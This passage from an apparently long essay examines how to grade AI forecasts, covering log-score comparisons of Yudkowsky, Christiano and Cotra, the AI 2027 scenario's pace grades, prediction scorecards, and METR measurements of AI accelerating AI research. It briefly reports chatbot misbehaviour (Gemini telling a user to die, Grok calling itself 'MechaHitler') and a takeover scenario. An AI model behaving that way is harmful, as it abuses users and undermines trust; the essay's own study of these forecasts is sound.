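The value of that credit depends on whether the grader scores the date alone or the date and method together. Suppose a critic in 2020 gave a 40% chance of AGI between 2025 and 2035, with 30% through a new approach and 10% through larger deep-learning systems. Cotra gave the same period 10%, which we can assume was all through deep learning. If AGI then arrives through deep learning, the critic is 2 bits ahead on the date but level with Cotra on the date and method together. Someone who wants to know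 whom to trust about dates can use the date score. Someone choosing between two models of progress should use the combined score, because AGI did not arrive through the new approach, which was the critic's main reason for expecting it early.

### Who may say what a model implied

Graders often have to work with predictions that critics of a model attribute to it. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed three events he considered more likely in Christiano's world than in his own: unexceptional programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model.

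Christiano rejected two of them. He didn't expect there ever to be many programmers earning $10 million, and he didn't think anybody would spend $10 trillion on one model until after the world had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. He assumed that Yudkowsky, too, expected society to devote that much to training an AI eventually. He was happy to bet on rapid growth, and offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10%, driven by automation. (Four years at 10% add up to 46%, so this is well short of a doubling.)

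Suppose a grader ignores these objections, gives each of Yudkowsky's three events a 25% chance by 2045 under Christiano's model and 2% under Yudkowsky's, and treats them as independent. If none of them happens, Christiano's model loses 1.2 bits. If the grader counts only the prediction about growth, the loss is 0.4 bits. Two-thirds of the evidence against Christiano in the first score would therefore come from predictions he had disowned. That score would also overstate the evidence by treating three consequences of one economic boom as independent.

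It was reasonable for Yudkowsky to describe what he thought rapid, AI-driven growth would look like from inside, since opponents sometimes see consequences that a model's holder has missed. But he also stood to gain if the list was wrong. Letting a model's holders alone decide what it predicts is no better, because they can disown any prediction that starts to look bad. Christiano's response avoided most of this trouble because he gave it in 2022, long before any of the events could resolve, and put a number on the prediction he accepted. Numbers on the two he rejected would have helped too, since "not many $10 million programmers" might mean 1% or 10%.

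When a forecaster declines to give numbers, graders have to infer them. In the 2025 thread, the commenter who had compared 2050 to a life expectancy used Yudkowsky's public remarks and his bets on extinction by 2030 to infer a median of 2029 "with very wide credible intervals", and asked if Yudkowsky would call this his own doctrine. The exercise was partly a joke, and it shows how shaky such inferences are. Bets on extinction are poor evidence of belief because the winner cannot spend the money afterwards. Once returns on the money are included, Yudkowsky's even-odds bet could also have been profitable for him even if he thought the chance of extinction was well below a half. In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, reported that its researchers collectively gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not having arrived by 2035. A hostile grader could cite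 that report to attribute long timelines to him, although the kindergarten remark would let a friendly grader attribute short ones.

Yudkowsky explains his silence in a passage that Randall quotes. He calls naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and fears that probabilities put into words would be stupider than his intuitions. That may well be true of him, but his silence also means that others can't score his intuitions as right or wrong, though they can still judge his arguments about Cotra's method.

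Attributing a forecast to an organisation is even riskier. Cotra wrote in 2020 that her estimates were "very much in flux" and did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view. One researcher who replied to Yudkowsky in December 2025 thought a median of about 30 years was still a fair summary of the organisation's view at the time. The same researcher recalled that, of three Open Philanthropy reports, one had implied a much longer median than Cotra's and another a much shorter one. Someone else suggested using Christiano's 8% as a guess at Open Philanthropy's view of the Olympiad question. In the February thread, a commenter had offered Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet as evidence in the argument over Cotra's report, and Shlegeris pointed out that Christiano is not Cotra. He was right, and the same objection applies to using Christiano's forecast as Open Philanthropy's.

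### Keeping a record that nobody can improve later

People tend to misremember forecasts in their own favour, and even an honest mistake can be large enough to decide an argument. In the December discussion, Yudkowsky had cited superforecasters as giving a 1% chance to an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025. A respondent looked up the tournament he seemed to have in mind and found that their 5th percentile for the event was 2025, so they had given it at least 5%. Yudkowsky's own forecast was 16%, which would put him 4 bits ahead of the superforecasters using the misremembered figure, but at most 1.7 bits ahead using the recorded one.

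Advance registration prevents forecasters from reporting a model's hits and leaving out its misses. Each forecaster publishes a dated statement of the question, the probability, and the source that will settle it. This also stops forecasters from adjusting their answers to their standing in the contest. MacKay admits that when he was leading York's first football tournament with a few games to go, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to make sure of winning. He concludes that players should submit all their forecasts in advance. For AI, this means registering the whole set at the start, with conditional probabilities where one milestone depends on another. Later revisions are welcome but go in a separate column.

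Some forecasters have reasons to keep their views private. In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one person remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which advisers close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously, but feared that saying so publicly would draw others into building AI. Others argued about whether Open Philanthropy had held back Davidson's report, which implied shorter timelines than Cotra's, until ChatGPT had made such views respectable. The report appeared two months after ChatGPT, but an engineer who had worked on the report said that its basic model had existed in a spreadsheet since December 2021. Another participant wished that people would publish hashes of the beliefs they couldn't publish. A hash is a short code computed from a text that reveals nothing useful about it, but anyone who later sees the text can recompute the code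 and confirm that the text hasn't changed. If a hash of the spreadsheet had been posted in 2021, anyone who later saw the spreadsheet could have checked the engineer's claim.

Registration alone does not stop people from advertising only their successes. Suppose Ana gives 60% and Ben 40% to each of ten independent events, and five of them happen. Ana can truthfully cite those five as 2.9 bits of evidence in her favor, and Ben can cite the other five as 2.9 bits in his. Over all ten questions, the evidence cancels exactly. The remedy is to settle the full list of questions before any of them resolves, include questions that each side expects to win, and keep unresolved and badly worded questions visible so that nobody can quietly drop them.

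The two sides also need to answer the same questions. MacKay points out that scores from tournaments on different sets of events can't be compared fairly, because some events are harder to predict than others. Christiano also wanted more shared questions, and wrote in 2022 that it would be better to have "a bigger portfolio of bets". He had looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could lose or gain something substantial, but they found none that would resolve in time.

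Each entry on the list should also show whether the model's holder accepts it as an implication of the model. If the holder rejects a prediction, the grader asks for a replacement number and scores that. If the holder gives no number, the grader can still report a range. For example, if readers can agree only that Yudkowsky in 2020 would have given AGI a probability between 15% and 60% of arriving from 2025 to 2035, then its arrival in those years would put him between 0.6 and 2.6 bits ahead of Cotra.

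## Grading a detailed scenario by its pace: AI 2027

A scenario cannot receive a log score because it describes a single course of events and gives no probabilities. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) attached dated figures for test scores, revenue and computing power to a story they called "one of many possible futures". They were specific on purpose. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland says that people had talked about AI takeover without working through what it would look like, and that the authors wanted to fill that gap.

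AI 2027 is so detailed that it was bound to get something wrong. Its authors grade it by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario, rather than by counting its errors.

### Calculating the pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method in which the forecaster writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, and adjusts the timing of later predictions to match. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

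SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can fix real problems in software projects. The best score was 72% at the start of the scenario, and AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. This was a rise of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so the multiplier is 2.5/13, or 0.19, if progress is measured linearly. Equal gains get harder near the top of a test, so a grader might prefer to measure the fall in the failure rate on a log scale. That gives 0.15, which is hardly different.

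| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| OpenAI's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Two different curves | Close to one, behind the other | 1.04 or 0.66 |
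| AI's speed-up of AI software research | Faster than the authors now estimate | Hard to observe | 0.17 |

The SWE-bench figure comes from the straight-line calculation above. The revenue figure follows from Lifland's remark that revenue and valuation averaged 80%. Overall, the authors estimate that progress on their quantitative predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, using data up to the end of 2025.

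The authors judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule too, but some deserve little credit. They admit that a long passage about training models to follow a written specification was already true when they published it. They had the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals, and now think the lead is 0 to 2 months. They also expected no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when Google's Gemini told a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". The prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted. Users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour, and the authors can't say how far the exclusion covers it.

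### Choices that move the grade

The 65% depends on how the authors averaged their predictions. They averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors prefer categories because they are more uncertain about what AI will be able to do with computing power than about how much of it companies will have. The seven predictions also share a cause, so they shouldn't count as independent, just as Ana's two later milestones shouldn't.

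Weighting the categories equally is still a judgement call. Someone who thinks AI's contribution to AI research drives takeoff would look first at the 17%, while someone who trusts customer spending more than test results would look at revenue and conclude that the scenario is running slightly late.

For time horizons (the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate), the grade depends on which curve progress is compared with. The graph the authors published in 2025 contained an error. Progress has run at 0.66 of the pace predicted by that graph's curve, and at 1.04 of the pace predicted by a central curve from the model they were using at the time. A grader scoring the forecasters should use 0.66, because readers saw that curve and the authors could otherwise replace any prediction that failed. For scoring the model of progress, 1.04 is fairer, because the error was in drawing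 the graph. A grader should report the figure that fits what is being scored and not average the two.

The grade for AI's speed-up of AI research is even harder to interpret. The authors wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. They later decided that their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 had been too high. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

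The blog Second Thoughts took the resulting 17% to mean that the speed-up was only 17% of its predicted size. Kokotajlo replied that the line had about the expected slope but had started lower. Lifland wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would make it 83% of the prediction. Since Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their own number inconsistently, other people are likely to misread it.

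Suppose AI 2027 originally estimated that AI multiplied the pace of software research by 1.25 in April 2025, and predicted a multiplier of 1.5 by the end of the year. Its authors now believe the multiplier rose from 1.05 to 1.3 over that period. Measured from the original starting estimate, it rose by 0.05 instead of 0.25, a pace of 20%. Measured from the revised one, it rose by the full 0.25, a pace of 100%. On these numbers, the world is about seven months behind the scenario and will stay seven months behind if the multiplier keeps rising at the predicted rate. A pace of 20% would instead imply a delay that grows every month. It would be better to report this measure in months, because neither percentage properly describes a fixed delay.

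### From pace to dates

In the scenario, takeoff lasts throughout 2027, starting 21 months after publication and ending 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would start after 32 months, in late 2027, and end after 51 months, in mid-2029. Using a different average for the pace would give different dates.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |
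| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the start of takeoff by eleven months. These dates mark the beginning and end of takeoff, not a margin of error.

The AI Futures Project then adjusted the 65% dates because it expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow. Its quantitative model moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model omits the automation of hardware research, which would make the dates earlier. The adjusted dates depend heavily on the model and its assumptions, as well as on the grade.

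Stretching the scenario's calendar keeps every event in its original order, but the table of measures suggests that the order is changing, since revenue arrived early and test scores arrived late. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent record of 53 predictions from the scenario, found a similar mismatch in April 2026. Most predictions about AI abilities were behind schedule, but Anthropic had reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before an AI does so in the scenario. *AI 2027 Tracker* concludes that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them, although finding software flaws is itself a capability. The example is still a problem for a single multiplier, which cannot make one event a year early and another several months late.

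Applying the 2025 pace to events in 2027 raises a deeper difficulty. In the scenario, progress in 2025 comes mainly from people and computing power, while in 2027 it comes increasingly from AI systems doing research. Ana and Ben could agree that 2025 ran at 65% and still disagree about 2027, because Ana would say that the feedback loop had not begun yet and Ben would say that it never will. The 2025 pace supports the later dates only if the two periods are connected, which is part of what they dispute.

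### The August and November regradings

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Progress had sped up in some respects. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario during the spring, and Lifland thought valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario, at close to the $1 trillion predicted for April 2026.

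The new grading also used a different list of predictions. It left out test scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and graded AI's speed-up of research separately for public and internal models. Dropping a measure with a pace of 0.19 raises the average even if AI progress hasn't changed, while dropping computing power, which was mostly on schedule, may lower it. Regrading the original list alongside the new one would have shown how much of the increase came from AI progress, though old predictions may well be a poor guide to the current pace.

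The largest error in August was in public salience, a survey measure of how much attention people pay to AI, which had not risen. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo relayed the objection that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so salience belongs in a grade of the scenario but not in an estimate of when takeoff will come. He agreed that the authors perhaps should have left it out of the estimate, which would have made the estimated dates earlier. Another commenter argued for trusting the survey over the authors' impression that AI had become more salient, because the people they meet are unusually likely to care about AI. Kokotajlo agreed that readers with no other information should trust the survey.

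In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese Communist Party consolidates the country's AI projects and gives computing power a high priority. The AI Futures Project considers this a miss, since it would probably have heard by now if this had happened. A miss like this is hard to grade by pace because the event could still happen in, say, 2028, which would mean the scenario was early. If it never happens, no multiplier applies, and an average that omits it will make the scenario look better than it should.

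The authors calculated that an "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo was struck that the result agreed with three other methods, which extrapolated time horizons, AI's speed-up of coding, and revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because time horizons, research speed-up and revenue are also used to estimate the pace, so a misleading measure would distort both results.

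The grade had little effect on the authors' forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder forward by one month because of it. All three had seen the same grade, but Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median had already moved much further, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, mostly because time horizons were doubling faster than the authors had thought and because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

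Then in November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level they place five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. At the August grade of 75% of the scenario's pace, the world would have been about five months behind by then, so this one measure puts events about ten months further along than that grade implied. In February, AI's contribution to research had been the measure furthest behind schedule.

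The new figure is uncertain, as METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the estimate covers one company. It also measures overall progress, so it can't be compared directly with the speed-up of software research that the authors graded in February. It still counts against the assumption of a constant pace, because even if the estimate were far off, the scenario would be much closer to schedule on this measure than 17%.

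It also provides a forecast that a grader can score properly. In August, the most aggressive of the authors' models gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. If METR's central estimate is right, that forecast's log score is below −4.6 bits, more than 2.3 bits worse than a forecast of 20% would have scored. The model was too slow, and the scenario it was meant to improve on was closer to METR's estimate. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

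### One path, and nobody to compare it with

In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, and that their medians were somewhat later. They should therefore have expected a pace below 100%. Lifland's 2030 median for a superhuman coder was about 62 months after publication, compared with 23 in the scenario, which implies a constant pace of 37%. The observed pace of 65% was a good deal faster than that.

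The way AI 2027 was written may have made its scenario faster still. Its writers worked one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. If a writer picks the most likely next step each time, the dates can come out early even when every step is reasonable. For example, a scenario might have four steps, each with a 50% chance of taking 3 months, a 30% chance of taking 6 and a 20% chance of taking 12. If the writer always chooses the most likely duration, the scenario lasts 12 months. The chance that all four steps go that fast is only 6%, and the median total is 21 months. A forecaster who believed these probabilities would expect reality to run at 57% of the scenario's pace.

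A grader therefore needs probabilities for that pace from both the authors and a rival forecaster before calling 65% a pass or a fail.

Few rivals have offered a list of predictions to compare with *AI 2027*, though *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) comes close. It predicts that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers by the end of 2027, and denies the scenario's claim that by July 2027 people will be able to make a game of 2025 quality in a month. These predictions clearly disagree with *AI 2027*, but much less with the people who wrote it. In a reply, one of them agrees with most of the list in the median case and says that *AI 2027* was at roughly the 80th percentile of how fast they expected progress to be.

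Suppose this author gave a 20% chance to progress at least as fast as the scenario, and the critic gave 2%. If progress is slower, the critic outscores the author by 0.3 bits. If it is as fast or faster, the author outscores the critic by 3.3 bits. The critic might therefore deserve almost no credit for an uneventful 2027, even if they felt entirely vindicated by it.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups of forecasters over the same 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what those leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months, or 33% to 100% of the promised pace. So a scenario that predicted overly fast progress may still have been more accurate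 than most of the alternatives, but we can't say by how much without rival forecasts of the quantities that *AI 2027* covered.

A column for a rival forecast would need probabilities for the same questions and deadlines, registered on the same day. Suppose that in April 2025 Ana's probabilities had favored a world like *AI 2027* and Ben had expected slower progress.

| Question | Result | Ana | Ben | Evidence |
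|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 | Below 76% | 10% | 40% | 2 bits for Ben |
| Is OpenAI worth $500 billion by the end of June 2025? | No | 50% | 80% | 0.7 bits for Ben |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $15–25 billion | 50% | 25% | 1 bit for Ana |

Each percentage is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual result, given the results in the earlier rows. The average pace on these three measures is about 60%, which sounds respectable for Ana, but Ben finishes 1.7 bits ahead. Suppose Ben had instead expected AI revenue to stall and had given only 5% to the range where it landed. Ana would then beat him by 3.3 bits on that question and finish 0.6 bits ahead overall, although the average pace would still be about 60%.

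The blog Second Thoughts originally argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect something more complicated would make the same predictions until very capable AI arrives. Lifland objected that plenty of evidence would separate the two views earlier, though it would need careful interpretation. The blog then changed its claim to say that the predictions do not diverge "much". Filling in Ben's column would show whether Lifland or the blog is right.

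### Scorecards that count hits

Most graders of AI forecasts count how many predictions came true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits and 67% with full credit.

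The range is much wider for the most recent set, from 2025. Those predictions produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the hit rate is anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on how partial hits are counted. A prediction counts as a partial hit if it was right in direction but failed on a condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The report's authors grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. They also publish a reason for every verdict and never edit the original wording, so readers can regrade the whole list.

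The report gives no credit for predictions that come true late. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would explicitly become part of the trade war between the United States and China. It recorded a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The event took about four years instead of one, which is a pace of about 25%. The report defends its rule on the ground that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". The rule is sensible for a list of one-year predictions, but it discards information that matters for models of progress, because a grader who records only misses cannot distinguish someone who predicted the right events four years early from someone who predicted events that never came.

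Partial credit is even less consistent when the grader invents the scale afterwards. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) evaluates *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. The evaluation called revenue his clearest miss, because he had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the highest available estimate was $60 billion. A commenter thought being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially as it was not yet April. The evaluator agreed that the rating seemed harsh and changed some wording.

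Suppose revenue was $5 billion when the essays appeared in June 2024. Reaching $60 billion is 60% of the $100 billion target. On an exponential trend, growing twelvefold is 83% of the way to the predicted twentyfold increase. The prediction also had three months left to run, and the trend would have reached only $69 billion by March, so revenue grew at 95% of the predicted pace. The same figure can look like a clear miss or a near hit depending on the calculation, and nobody had agreed beforehand which one to use.

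One reader built a live scorecard for the essays. After about two years, it listed three predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as open. The prediction that open-source AI would fade was marked wrong because the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. That is correct if "fade" meant that open models would fall far behind, but the prediction was right if it meant only that the most capable models would remain proprietary. AGI by 2027, the claim most people remember from the essays, was still open, so the three-to-one tally provides very little evidence for or against it.

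The choice of denominator can matter as much as the verdicts. *AI 2027 Tracker* counts 27 of its 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Nine of the others were not yet testable, and leaving them out raises the figure to 61%. Another 13 were "emerging", meaning that evidence had begun to appear but was not conclusive. Leaving those out too gives 27 of 31, or 87%. All three percentages are correct, so a supporter and a critic of *AI 2027* could each quote a different one in good faith.

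A hit rate does not show how surprising the hits were, even if everyone accepts it. If the State of AI Report had given each of its 69 predictions a 50% chance and a sceptic had given each 20%, the report would finish 19 bits ahead, counting partial hits as misses and treating the predictions as independent. If the sceptic had said 45%, the report's lead would be less than a tenth of a bit. The State of AI Report says that most of its predictions concerned unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing, which would put its lead nearer to 19 bits. To check this, a reader would need someone else's probabilities from before each deadline.

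## Measurements that could separate the models

Forecasters who disagree could each register probabilities for four kinds of measurement: the shape of the trend in AI capabilities, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, the spread of AI through the economy, and sudden jumps above trend. All four produced new data in 2026. Hardly anyone had written down beforehand what the rival models implied for these measurements, so most of the data is only suggestive and can't be used to score the models.

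### The shape of the capability trend

If AI speeds up AI research, the trend in capabilities should bend upwards. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the level of capability and the curve approaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think a self-improvement loop could in principle produce such growth, but note that in finite systems friction usually slows it long before that date, producing an S-shaped curve. Someone who sees AI as a good tool expects steady exponential growth as long as companies keep adding money and computing power. Someone who expects hardware, data or ideas to run short expects the trend to flatten.

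The shape can't separate every pair of models. Christiano's model and *AI 2027* both imply acceleration, and Narayanan and Kapoor's model is compatible with any of these shapes because it concerns how slowly people adopt what the laboratories produce.

The most quoted trend is METR's time horizon. METR's notes on Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post about the same release, calculated that horizons were by then growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 110 days, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024.

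METR published its newest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months.

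Horizons have therefore grown faster since 2024 than before. That is not enough to support Ana's model, in which a feedback loop should make the growth rate keep rising. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested this on four measures of capability, including METR's horizon and Epoch AI's own index of many benchmarks. It fitted eight curves to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

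Three of the four measures accelerated. On those three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on coding problems that allow five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

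A better training method would produce a pair of straight lines, while a feedback loop would produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. The evidence only slightly favours the view of AI as a good tool, since several steepening curves predicted individual measures about as well. The data also ended in April, and the three measures that accelerated depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

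A flattening trend would be hard to spot early. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve to its data because the first half of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimated ceilings.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR had reported no slowdown by November, but the forecast period has another year to run. The prediction had no probability attached and nobody registered a rival forecast, so it cannot be scored.

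### How the choice of tasks shapes the curve

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its plot in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The best models were reaching that limit just as the shape of the curve was becoming most informative.

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The paper's method also predicted held-out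 results better than METR's on all 12 scores tried.

These findings are consistent with the exponential trend. Plotting each system's underlying ability without converting it to human time, then rescaling the result to fit METR's chart, produced almost exactly the same curve. The flat stretch has therefore barely distorted the overall curve so far. But nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where METR's old tasks ended.

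Suppose AI ability rises by one step every four months, and each doubling of task length adds one step of difficulty up to 16 hours but only half a step after that. The horizon will double every four months until it reaches 16 hours, and every two months after that. Ana would mistake the speedup for evidence of her feedback loop, even though AI was improving no faster than before. If each doubling beyond 16 hours added more than one step instead, the curve would flatten, and Ben would wrongly take this as support for his model.

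Changing the tasks can also change the shape of the curve. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its tasks. A doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 2.6. At that rate a sixteenfold rise becomes a 28-fold one, so joining old points to new ones may show some acceleration that comes from the tasks. METR's own check is reassuring about the long run, since the doubling time was 196 days with or without the new version. The November tasks add another join, and Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems measured on both sets of tasks.

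Costa's audit covered 62 AI systems up to August 2026, but only seven had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used to train them. Seven are too few for a grader to tell a feedback loop from a bigger budget, which requires comparing progress with computing power on the same systems. METR also supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results. Because those 52 share tasks and methods, they amount to far fewer than 52 independent confirmations. Costa chose the systems for the purpose and did not try to list every release, so these shares describe only the sample.

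Other complaints about time horizons matter less here because they concern the level of a trend rather than its shape. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Trends at very different levels can still have the same shape, and METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields.

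A fair question about the shape of the horizon's growth would use a single version of the tasks throughout. For example, Ana and Ben could forecast whether the horizon's second doubling on the November 2026 tasks will take at least 25% less time than its first. If Ana puts the probability at 60% and Ben at 25%, her model gains 1.3 bits over his if the answer is yes, and his gains 0.9 bits over hers if it is no.

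### How much faster AI research is going

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the most direct measurement of AI speeding up AI research. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated a doubled pace on well-specified tasks, compared with a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models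 are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Forecasters could still agree to use METR's published estimate to settle a question, but they would be relying on METR's judgement.

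Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Capabilities grow through larger training runs and better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and training runs keep growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up ninefold, the square of three.

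| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of better algorithms | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, the low end of what would not surprise METR | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times, with all developers' models included | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times, METR's central estimate | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times, the high end of what would not surprise METR | 5 times | 25 times |

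The table assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates about ten times, with a wide margin of error, because improvements get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but METR's range for the overall pace is wide enough to include both AI that is only a useful assistant and AI that has transformed the laboratory.

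Other measures are no more precise. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, METR's Kwa (2026) concludes that if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had predicted less than METR found. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the writer thought a fourfold speed-up of staff very unlikely, but promised to shorten their timelines radically if it proved real. A fourfold speed-up corresponds, by the arithmetic in the table,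 to an overall pace of 1.5 times, the bottom of METR's confidence interval for the index. If Cotra's assumptions are roughly right, the writer's condition for shortening their timelines has probably been met.

These forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but we can't use them to tell whose model is right. The AI Futures Project also expects a feedback loop, and was wrong mainly about its timing. No one who expects steady progress or slow adoption seems to have registered a probability for the same quantity, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio between the models.

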